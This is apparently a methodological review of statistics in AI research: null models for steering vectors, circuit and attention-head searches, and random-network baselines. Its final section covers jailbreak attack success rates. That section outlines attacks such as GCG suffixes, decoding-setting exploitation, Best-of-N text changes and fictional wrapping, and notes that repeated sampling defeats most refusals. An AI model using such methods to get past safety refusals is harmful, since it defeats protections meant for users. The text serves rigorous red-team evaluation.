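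Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched side effects instead of length. They compared the predictions of the steered and unsteered models on neutral prompts using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then adjusted the strength of every vector until its average KL divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. For small pushes,

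KL ≈ ½*c*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*,

where the matrix *F*, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. Doubling the strength roughly quadruples the side effects, and a vector in a sensitive direction gets a smaller *c*.

They compared the real vector with 320 vectors from each of three null families:

- *Isotropic* vectors point in random directions, with every direction equally likely.
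- *PCA* vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most.
- *Sign-randomised* vectors, also called label-shuffled, come from the real pairs. The researcher swaps the two sides of each pair with a probability of one half, then averages the differences as before.

The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Null vectors at least as strong as the real one | Holm-corrected p-value | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector |
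|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues required a corrected p-value below 0.01 for each family, but their initial run used only 100 null vectors per family, too few to meet this standard. Even if no null vector matches the real one, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and the Holm correction for three families raises it to 3/101, or about 0.03. Getting below 0.01 takes at least 300 null vectors per family.

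With 320, the real vector passed against the isotropic and PCA families and failed against the sign-randomised one. The failure was narrow, and the vector would have passed at the usual 5% level. The observed rate was 4 in 320, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, so a longer run might have reversed the result.

### Why shuffled vectors can point along the real one

A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one, even though swapping the labels at random is supposed to remove the concept. To see why, suppose that 100 pairs all have the same difference, *d*. After random swaps, perhaps 55 pairs contribute +*d* and 45 contribute −*d*. Their average is 0.1*d*, which is shorter than the real vector but points in the same direction. Scaling it up to match the real vector's side effects then restores its full strength. Nearly half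 of the sign-randomised vectors would be identical to the real one and nearly half would be its exact opposite, so even an excellent vector would fail the test.

Real pairs agree only partly. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

*A* = rms(*d*ᵢ · *u*) / rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i*, *u* is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over all the pairs. *A* is close to 1 when most of each pair's difference lies along the real vector. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. For the vector tested, *A* was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, simulated standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

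The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. The p-value is still valid if the two sides of each pair are exchangeable, but failing the test may only mean that the real vector is hard to distinguish from near-copies of itself. This matters most for good vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering is more reliable when the pairs' differences agree, which is also when shuffled vectors are most likely to resemble the real one. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting *A* and the cosines alongside the p-value. Both can be computed from activations the researcher already has.

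The 960 null vectors also show how the effect depends on direction. Isotropic vectors had 26% of the real vector's effect on average. Null vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73%, and those with a cosine of about 0.9 had 97%. Reversing the real vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90. Direction matters, but vectors well away from the real one still had most of its effect. Luo and colleagues analysed only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and did so after seeing the main results.

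### Does the vector encode the concept it is named after?

A steering vector can outperform every null and still be labeled with the wrong behavior. In Luo and colleagues' contrast pairs, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". A null made by randomly swapping the answers within pairs therefore can't distinguish a vector for correcting the user from one for saying no.

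To separate them, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested vectors for two models with two scoring methods. When the user was wrong, the vectors raised the score in all four combinations. When the user was right, they lowered it in three of the four, as they would if they made the model oppose the user regardless of the facts. In free-form answers judged by human raters, the vector for DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the rate of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points, without a clear loss when the user was right. The vector for Qwen3-14B raised that rate by less than 2 points.

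A vector can also have a good average effect but do harm on some questions. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the seventh-lowest of the vector's 128 individual effects with the same figure for the null vectors. The vector's figure was −1.5, which wasn't significantly better than in any null family, so the vector failed the complete test. This failure is hard to interpret because they hadn't measured how often a good vector would pass this part of the test.

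They later showed that the complete test can be passed, using vectors that made a model continue English text in French. These passed in both models tried, with 999 null vectors per family. Instead of fully random swaps, they swapped exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16. This cancels anything that all the pairs have in common, so it should produce fewer near-copies. But the design doesn't permit leaving every pair unswapped, so the permitted arrangements don't form a group, and the usual proof that the p-value is valid doesn't apply. The vectors also no longer passed when a check allowed for a small departure from exchangeability.

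### A study of 109 frozen settings

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four models. For each behaviour, Raj scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tried eight non-zero strengths at nine layers around the best one. In a 32-layer model, that is 118 different settings for each behaviour. Raj used validation questions to choose the layer, and chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Steering each behaviour up and down under all three limits produced 109 different non-zero settings, which Raj froze before testing them on new questions.

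On average, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so the winner's curse was tiny. The differences between settings were apparently much larger than the noise, and the limits on side effects sometimes ruled out the highest-scoring strengths.

The side effects were less predictable. Under the 1-point budget, 24 non-zero settings had passed on the selection questions, but only 9 passed on new ones. The rule required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the budget, so a setting could pass narrowly by luck and then fail. Raj notes that a setting could also fail because its interval was wide, even if it did little harm. The rule did not cover benchmarks that played no part in the choice, and under the 3-point budget, accuracy on one of these, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average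 of 10 points.

For each frozen setting, Raj drew three kinds of null vector, 20 of each. The norm-matched vectors were random directions with the same length as the real vector. The KL-matched vectors were random directions with about the same side effects as the real vector on prompts about the other six behaviours. The label-shuffled vectors came from randomly swapped pairs and were rescaled to the real vector's length.

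| Vector | Average gain on test questions | Settings where the real vector beat the null's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.124 | – |
| Norm-matched | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| KL-matched | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

With only 20 null vectors, the smallest possible p-value for one setting is 1/21 (about 0.048), so Raj treats the last column as descriptive. The 109 settings also aren't independent, because they come from only 28 vectors at different strengths and signs. Even so, useless vectors would beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 draws only 5 to 10% of the time, far less often than the real ones did.

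### Why the two results look different

Raj's label-shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average, while some of Luo and colleagues' matched the real vector. These results are compatible because shuffled vectors point along the real one about as often as against it, so their effects largely cancel in an average even if the strongest vectors have large effects. The last column of Raj's table is more comparable with SteerCheck, and there the label-shuffled null was again the hardest to beat. In Llama 3.1, the real vector exceeded that null's 97.5th percentile at only 17 of 32 settings.

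Averaging may also explain why random vectors had no net effect in Raj's study, although isotropic vectors had 26% of the real effect in SteerCheck. Raj counted movement in the intended direction as a gain, and averaged settings meant to increase a behaviour with settings meant to reduce it. If any disturbance tends to make a model less sycophantic, random vectors will appear to help when the aim is to reduce sycophancy and to hurt when the aim is to increase it. The average will then be close to zero even though the disturbance changes the model's behaviour. Similarly, in Raj's test of free-form answers, a judge model's rating of hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4 rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

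Neither study searched over layers for the null vectors. Luo and colleagues adjusted each null vector's strength but kept the layer fixed, and Raj tested the null vectors at the layer that had worked best for the real vector. Both studies still support the claim that a vector built from contrasting examples usually changes the measured behaviour more than an arbitrary vector with similar side effects. Raj's results extend this to several models and behaviours, while SteerCheck's larger null samples show how many other directions can produce much of the effect.

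## Test a circuit, attention head or other component found by search

Besides steering a model, researchers try to find the parts of it that already produce a behaviour. A standard test case is indirect object identification. GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary", not "John". The model has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, each of which can read what earlier ones added to the residual stream. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 such connections, or edges. A circuit search looks for the small share of edges that the task depends on.

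### How an automated search works

1. Collect prompts for the task and choose a score, such as the difference between the logits of the two names.
2. Write a corrupted version of each prompt that lacks the information the model needs, for example by changing the names. Run the model on both versions and store the activations.
3. Score each edge by replacing the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted run and measuring how much the output changes. This is called activation patching.
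4. Keep the edges with the largest effects.
5. Run the model with only those edges intact and corrupted values everywhere else, and measure how well it still reproduces the behaviour.

The methods differ mainly in steps 3 and 4. ACDC goes through the edges and deletes any whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Attribution patching estimates every edge's effect at once from the model's gradients. Other methods train an on-off switch for each edge, with a penalty for leaving many of them on.

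Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They tried 11 thresholds, chose one per model on validation prompts, and tested the resulting circuits on 225 other prompts. Each of the 75 circuits did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. The random circuits were easy to beat because their edges did not have to connect.

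Step 5 also involves choosing which edges to keep intact. In the largest model, Makou and colleagues took the edges that ACDC had selected under all five of their input conditions. Accuracy was 12% with only those edges intact, and about 97% when they also kept every other edge leaving the same components, which they describe as the usual practice. A reader who sees only the 97% figure will think the search found nearly the whole mechanism.

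A circuit search has two kinds of breadth. A single run compares many candidates, such as 32,491 edges or the 1,089 places in Robbani's search. The analyst could also have run the whole search with other defensible settings. Testing on held-out prompts addresses the first kind but does little about the second, because other settings may lead to a different circuit that also does well on held-out prompts.

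### Five heads chosen from 144

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) searched GPT-2 small for attention heads that matter in a copying task. Each prompt listed four words and repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts and split them in half before measuring any head. On the first half, Huang set each head's output to zero in turn, recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell, and picked the five heads with the largest drops. Huang then measured those five on the second half and compared them with random sets of heads, using 1,000 sets of each kind.

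| Heads removed, one at a time | Average drop in log-probability, held-out prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

A drop of 0.412 cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. No random set produced a drop that large, so the p-value is 0.001 for both comparisons.

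Removing random heads tests whether the effect is specific to the chosen heads. Setting any head to zero gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, so removing almost any head might do some damage. Comparing the chosen heads with others from the same layers also rules out the possibility that any head at that depth would have as large an effect.

Comparing Huang's five heads with random heads doesn't account for the search, though, because Huang's were the best five of 144, while each random set is a single draw. On the prompts used for the search, no set of five has a higher average than the top five, so the comparison would almost certainly give a p-value of 0.001 even on pure noise. The four heads in *The Anxiety of Influence* had the same problem.

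The held-out half corrects this, because luck in the first ranking doesn't carry over to new prompts. In Huang's data, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so luck played little part in the choice.

Beating random heads on new prompts is weak evidence that the heads are specific to copying, since some heads matter more than others for almost any task. Huang tested whether the five matter more for copying than for simple addition. Disabling them lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads, but the p-value was 0.078. In a larger rerun, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller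 model, the same procedure gave a difference of 0.492 and a p-value of 0.001.

The evidence that the heads serve copying specifically is thus good in one model and weak in the other. Addition is also an awkward comparison, because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong. Four of GPT-2 small's five chosen heads are in the first two layers, whose output all later layers can use, so general disruption is a plausible explanation in that model.

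Huang also found an error in some existing code for removing heads. The code zeroed numbers after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. A held-out split might not catch this kind of error, because the code would make the same mistake on new prompts.

### Which random heads, and how many

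The result can depend on how the researcher matches the random heads to the tested ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 heads in a model that handles images and text. One set beat all 20 random sets matched on both layer and attention to the image, but it did not beat all 20 matched on layer alone. With only 20 random sets, one unusual set can keep the p-value from reaching its minimum of 0.048. For two of its results, the paper used 250 random sets, which lowers the minimum to 0.004.

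*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) used only five random sets per test, so a rank-based p-value could not go below 0.17. Its selection was less of a problem because it grouped heads by whether they were active together before measuring the damage from removing them.

A search that also tunes the number of heads needs a third set of examples. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) searched for heads that determine which panel of an image a model turns to next. It ranked heads on one set of examples, chose how many to keep on a second, and measured their effect on a third. The best number was 64 heads, which redirected the model in 44% of cases on the second set and 61.9% on the third, where random heads redirected it in 0.0%. The higher figure on the third set suggests that its examples were easier, so the exact percentage is not very informative, but the difference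 from random heads is far too large to be chance. The paper also discloses that this was the first of three searches.

### Rerun the head search on swapped pairs

Li and colleagues searched Pythia-410M using pairs of prompts. One side of a pair might contain 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and the other the reverse. They measured how much this difference changed the model's preference between two answer words, and looked for heads that carry the change. To build their selection-matched null, they reran the search 99 times with the two sides of randomly chosen pairs swapped.

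Several details kept the reruns comparable with the real search. Each rerun made separate random swaps in the prompts for choosing heads, the prompts for testing them and the prompts that supplied replacement activations. Copies of the same prompt always received the same swap. The search normally divides each score by the size of the count effect. That size can be almost zero after swapping, so Li and colleagues used an undivided score for the test. The real search scored 2.69, and none of the 99 reruns scored that high.

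The undivided score makes the test easier to pass than it looks. The formula prevents the score from exceeding the count effect, so that effect must be at least 2.69 in the real data. With 96 test pairs, random swaps typically cancel about nine tenths of the effect, and then no choice of heads could score close to 2.69. The result shows that the model responds consistently to the counts and that the search can find heads carrying the response, but it gives little evidence on whether these heads matter more than others.

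Other experiments in the paper address that question. Removing the chosen heads eliminated 87% of the count effect, while removing random heads from the same layers eliminated 7%. The chosen heads also kept most of their influence when the researchers changed the counts. In a separate test, Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only strings of symbols and yes-or-no answers, then removed them while the model answered questions about written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports.

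Li and colleagues could apply the swapping test only to the random symbol order, because the test needs at least eight distinct pairs of prompts and the other three orders supply one each. Held-out prompts don't help with those three orders either, because they are identical to the prompts used in the search. With all the Bs first, removing the one head the search picked eliminated 91% of the effect, against 2% for random heads, but Li and colleagues measured this on a single pair of prompts.

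### 15,840 ways to run one search

Mahale measured the second kind of breadth on the task with Mary and John, using a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of options. The analysis varied seven choices: the search objective, the method of removing edges, the type of corrupted prompt, the score, the size threshold, the wording and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Fewer than half, 7,561, found a circuit that met the threshold.

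A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is. Such claims could appear in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two specifications picked at random from the 7,561 produce claims that disagree 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, which 41% of specifications produced, places the behaviour in a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The second most common, which 28% produced, places it in a small circuit in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

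Agreeing on the score would reduce the disagreement most, but only to 59.4%. Agreeing on the sample of prompts would reduce it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Stability across samples and random seeds is therefore weak evidence of stability across settings. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with three seeds and different prompts overlapped by 80 to 100%, but another scoring rule might have found different circuits.

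Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes. When all sizes were pooled, the random circuits appeared more consistent than those found by search, with 67.7% of pairs disagreeing. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the circuits found by search were more consistent, with 27.5% of pairs disagreeing, compared with 42.3% for the random ones.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Disagreement, found by search | Disagreement, random |
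|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 components, so it always produces the same claim. This uninformative agreement made random circuits look better in the pooled comparison. Comparing circuits of equal size reversed the result, but ten-edge circuits make up just over half of those pairs, so they largely determine the average. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits still agreed more often. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that small circuits found by search carry more information than small random ones.

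The 73.2% is also not the chance that two real analysts would disagree, because analysts don't pick settings at random. In addition, 52% of the surviving specifications used the same score, because the other three scores rejected most circuits. Mahale tested one model on one task.

Smaller choices, such as how to break ties between equally scored heads, can also matter. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten heads in two versions of a model trained to write proofs. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule and fell sharply when they broke them at random. Two searches that both choose the head listed first when scores tie will agree for a reason unrelated to the model.

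A null distribution can account for some of a researcher's choices of settings. *Borrowed Geometry* did this for its choice of score and cut-off, which raised its p-value about tenfold. However, its null assumed four important heads, while the ablation experiments had identified five, and the fifth ranked only 114th of 192. Including the fifth head gives a p-value of 0.006 before accounting for the choice of score and cut-off. If accounting for that choice again raised the p-value tenfold, it would be about 0.06.

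### Can different circuits perform the same computation?

Two lists of edges can differ even when the model performs the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this by varying how common the words in the copying task were. ACDC found different circuits for rare and common words, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the model handles them with different mechanisms.

Further tests suggested the opposite. The researchers started with the edges that every condition shared and added edges found for only one condition. The resulting gain in accuracy under the other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain under that one. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Repeating the search with fresh prompts of the same type also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three repeats, yet each circuit did about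 as well on the other repeats' test prompts as on its own. The tests did detect real differences in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. If they were interchangeable in this way, the disagreement would be mostly about wording. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but circuits with the same accuracy often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.015.

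This test is inconclusive because many of the circuits hardly performed the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. Two circuits that are guessing will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the full model uses. The large, accurate circuits are more informative. Their kappa was also below 0.05, so they failed on different examples, whereas circuits performing exactly the same computation should fail on the same ones.

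Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples in the four larger models. This is well above 60%, but the circuits were also right 88 to 96% of the time, and two such circuits with unrelated errors would agree on roughly 79 to 92% of examples. The two studies therefore found much the same thing on this measure, and the case for a shared mechanism depends on the tests that added edges and exchanged prompts.

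Makou and colleagues kept the search settings fixed for each model and studied circuits that mostly retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, while Mahale varied the settings and kept many poor circuits. Differences between edge lists are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, and a claim such as "the early layers do this" needs testing under several settings. A researcher can get a more stable circuit by repeating the search on several samples and keeping the edges that most runs select. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about 5 points.

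### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to track the photographs. The analysis had tested each of the many small cubes into which the scan divided the brain, without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the untrained network, reduced each layer's activations to principal components, and checked whether each component correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some components correlated at *p* < 0.05, as about one in 20 should by chance. The researchers also trained a probe on each layer, and these probes predicted the opinion better than guessing.

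Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the scattered correlations, but not the probe's success. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" reveal the reviewer's opinion. The probe can therefore identify opinions accurately even though the network has not learned to recognise them.

A better null model for that conclusion is the same architecture with random weights. The researchers ran the same probe on 100 such networks per task and compared the results with those from the trained model.

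| What the probe predicted | Trained model against a simple baseline | Trained model against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a film review (BERT) | Better in every layer | No layer clearly better |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Location of a named place (Pythia-160M) | Much better | Better in the final layers |

The random networks in the third task had randomised layers but kept the trained word embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38%. Most of what a probe finds in a late layer may therefore come from the embeddings. A researcher who reports only the best layer has to compare it with the best layer of each random network.

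*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran its search for readable features on untrained copies of three models. Of the 175 features tested in each copy, none passed the search's threshold in two copies and 11 passed in the third. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 in the untrained copies and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models, where guessing would score 0.5. The untrained scores are a better baseline than 0.5, but one untrained copy per model is too few for a useful p-value.

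Comparing a trained model with random networks tests whether a result depends on training. It can't establish that the search found the right component, because the trained model could outscore every random network even if the researcher credits the wrong head.

### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats missing corrections as the easier problem. Its main argument is that the data often don't determine a single explanation, a condition called non-identifiability. In the paper's minimal example, an input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0. The table gives the output of the full model and of each possible circuit. Forcing a component outside the circuit has no effect.

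| | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with *B* only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the first three circuits all match the model perfectly. More prompts of the same kind, a stricter threshold or a selection-matched null won't distinguish them, because none of the three matches by luck. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between *A* and *B*, and either choice misses that the model uses both. Forcing the components one at a time identifies the correct circuit. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the alternatives.

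Real models seem to have this problem too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that picks the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both were right on every example. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit, about twice the overlap of two random sets of those sizes. The researchers also found a circuit of only three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

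The breadth of the search doesn't weaken the claim that a second circuit exists, because one example is enough to establish it. Finding a second circuit does weaken claims that a particular circuit is *the* mechanism. A circuit that works with the rest of the model turned off is sufficient for the task, but the intact model may also rely on other parts.

Researchers rarely state their assumptions on this point. *Position* (2026), which calls for interpretability papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, examined ten papers in detail and found that none had a section devoted to those assumptions. Its sample was too small and too selective to estimate how common the omission is. A researcher claiming that a circuit is unique should at least run a second search that penalises overlap with that circuit, and report any other circuit that performs as well.

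## Compare attack success rates at equal numbers of attempts

Red-teaming means testing a model with hostile requests to find its weaknesses. Researchers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, and this number can hide a search. One team may sample a single response to each harmful request and report a success rate of 31%. Another may sample hundreds of responses, count the request as a success if any of them was harmful, and report 89%. Both call the result ASR, but they have measured different things:

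- The one-attempt ASR is the share of requests that succeed when the attacker gets one response to each.
- Success within *K* attempts is the share of requests for which at least one of *K* responses succeeds.

Both are shares of requests, not of responses. A model that refuses each request 97% of the time will still have an ASR of about 95% within 100 attempts.

The reasoning is the same as for at least one false positive in *K* tests. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

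success within *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. The formula fits an attacker who sends the same prompt in separate conversations. Many attacks instead use the model's earlier refusals to write the next prompt, so *p* changes between attempts and the formula is only a rough guide.

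### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one request at a time, and it can be badly wrong when a researcher uses the average *p* for a whole set of requests. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time on each of 20 requests and 0.1% of the time on each of another 80. Attack B succeeds 5% of the time on every request.

| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack A as predicted from its average *p* | Attack B |
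|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| 50 | 24% | over 99.9% | 92% |

A's success rate is more than three times B's with one attempt, but with 50 attempts B succeeds on nearly four times as many requests as A. A succeeds on its 20 easy requests almost at once and then makes little progress. Predictions based on its average success rate miss this because they treat all 100 requests as moderately easy. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, the true success rate within two or more attempts is lower than the average *p* predicts.

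The ranking of real attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. An attack that uses a trained model to write its prompts had a higher success rate at one attempt than an attack that only makes random changes to the text. By 15 attempts, the random attack had overtaken it. Within 1,000 attempts, the random attack succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the attack that uses a trained model.

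A researcher who has saved the result of every attempt can calculate the whole curve. If a request succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the chance that *K* attempts drawn at random from those *n* include at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The average over all requests is an unbiased estimate of success within *K* attempts, for any *K* up to *n*. For a request that succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts, the formula gives 75% within 50 attempts. Putting *p* = 0.02 into the simpler formula gives 64%, and that method is too low on average.

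Estimating success beyond the number of attempts made requires an assumption about the requests that have never succeeded. Treating their chance of success as zero makes the estimate too low. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions made this way from 100 attempts per request missed the success rate within 1,000 attempts by an average of 12.0 percentage points. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This reduced the average error to 1.7 points, though the largest error was still 6 points. Under their assumption, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to *K*^(−*α*), where *K* is the number of attempts and *α* is estimated from the data. With *α* = 0.4, ten times as many attempts remove about 60% of the remaining failures.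 (One passage in the paper associates a small *α* with fast growth, but in the formula a small *α* means slow growth.)

### A published comparison of 392 attempts with one

The figures of 89% and 31% come from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One attack, GCG, searches for text to add to a request. After 500 search steps, they sampled a single response to each request, and 31% of the requests succeeded. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response for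 the judge, and 89% of the requests succeeded.

The paper concluded that Generation Exploitation was the more effective attack. But a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 392, so the comparison can't support that conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also get 392 attempts, using different texts that its search had produced along the way.

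They also sampled 49 responses at every setting to test whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. The one-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are), but success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

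If repetition is this effective, an attack has to outperform it. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline was a single response to the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times, without any attack. The requests succeeded 83% of the time. The best of the 17 attacks had a reported rate of 88%, give or take 4 points, and most of the others were below 60% on Llama 2.

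Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. They also set the temperature unusually high, at 2.0, and a fully matched comparison would use the same temperature for the attacks. Many of the requests were also not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The result shows that Chu and colleagues' single-response baseline was far too weak, but it doesn't establish that the best attack is useless.

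### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks with the same limit on calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second model to refine its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within five calls, while Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. This later gap is less than two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so it is safer to conclude that TAP lost its lead than that Best-of-N is better at 100 calls.

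Attacks can also arrange their attempts differently. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. On one model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scene. For each request, the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception received one response. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses and limited the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

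For the rewriting attack, this experiment reduced both the maximum number of responses, from 25 to 5, and the number of starting points, from 5 to 1. Each round builds on the one before, so a single search that starts badly may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the two effects. They also ran each version only once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

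What counts as an attempt isn't always obvious either. The original rewriting attack ran five searches per request and generated up to 25 responses in total, but only the final revision from each search was a candidate for the reported result. That could count as up to 25 attempts or as 5. He et al. count each response from the target model as a separate attempt, including refusals, blocked responses, responses in warm-up runs and every response in a batch. This rule is sensible because an attack uses information from responses even if the judge never scores them.

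Two attacks that call the target equally often can take different amounts of effort. The attack with the highest average success rate in He and colleagues' study needed only 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it also made many calls to a second model that rewrote its prompts. The study therefore counts those calls separately. Its count still leaves out the length of the responses, the price of the calls, and the work of writing prompt templates by hand.

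### How a judge's mistakes accumulate

With a single attempt, the ASR that a judge reports is on average

reported ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

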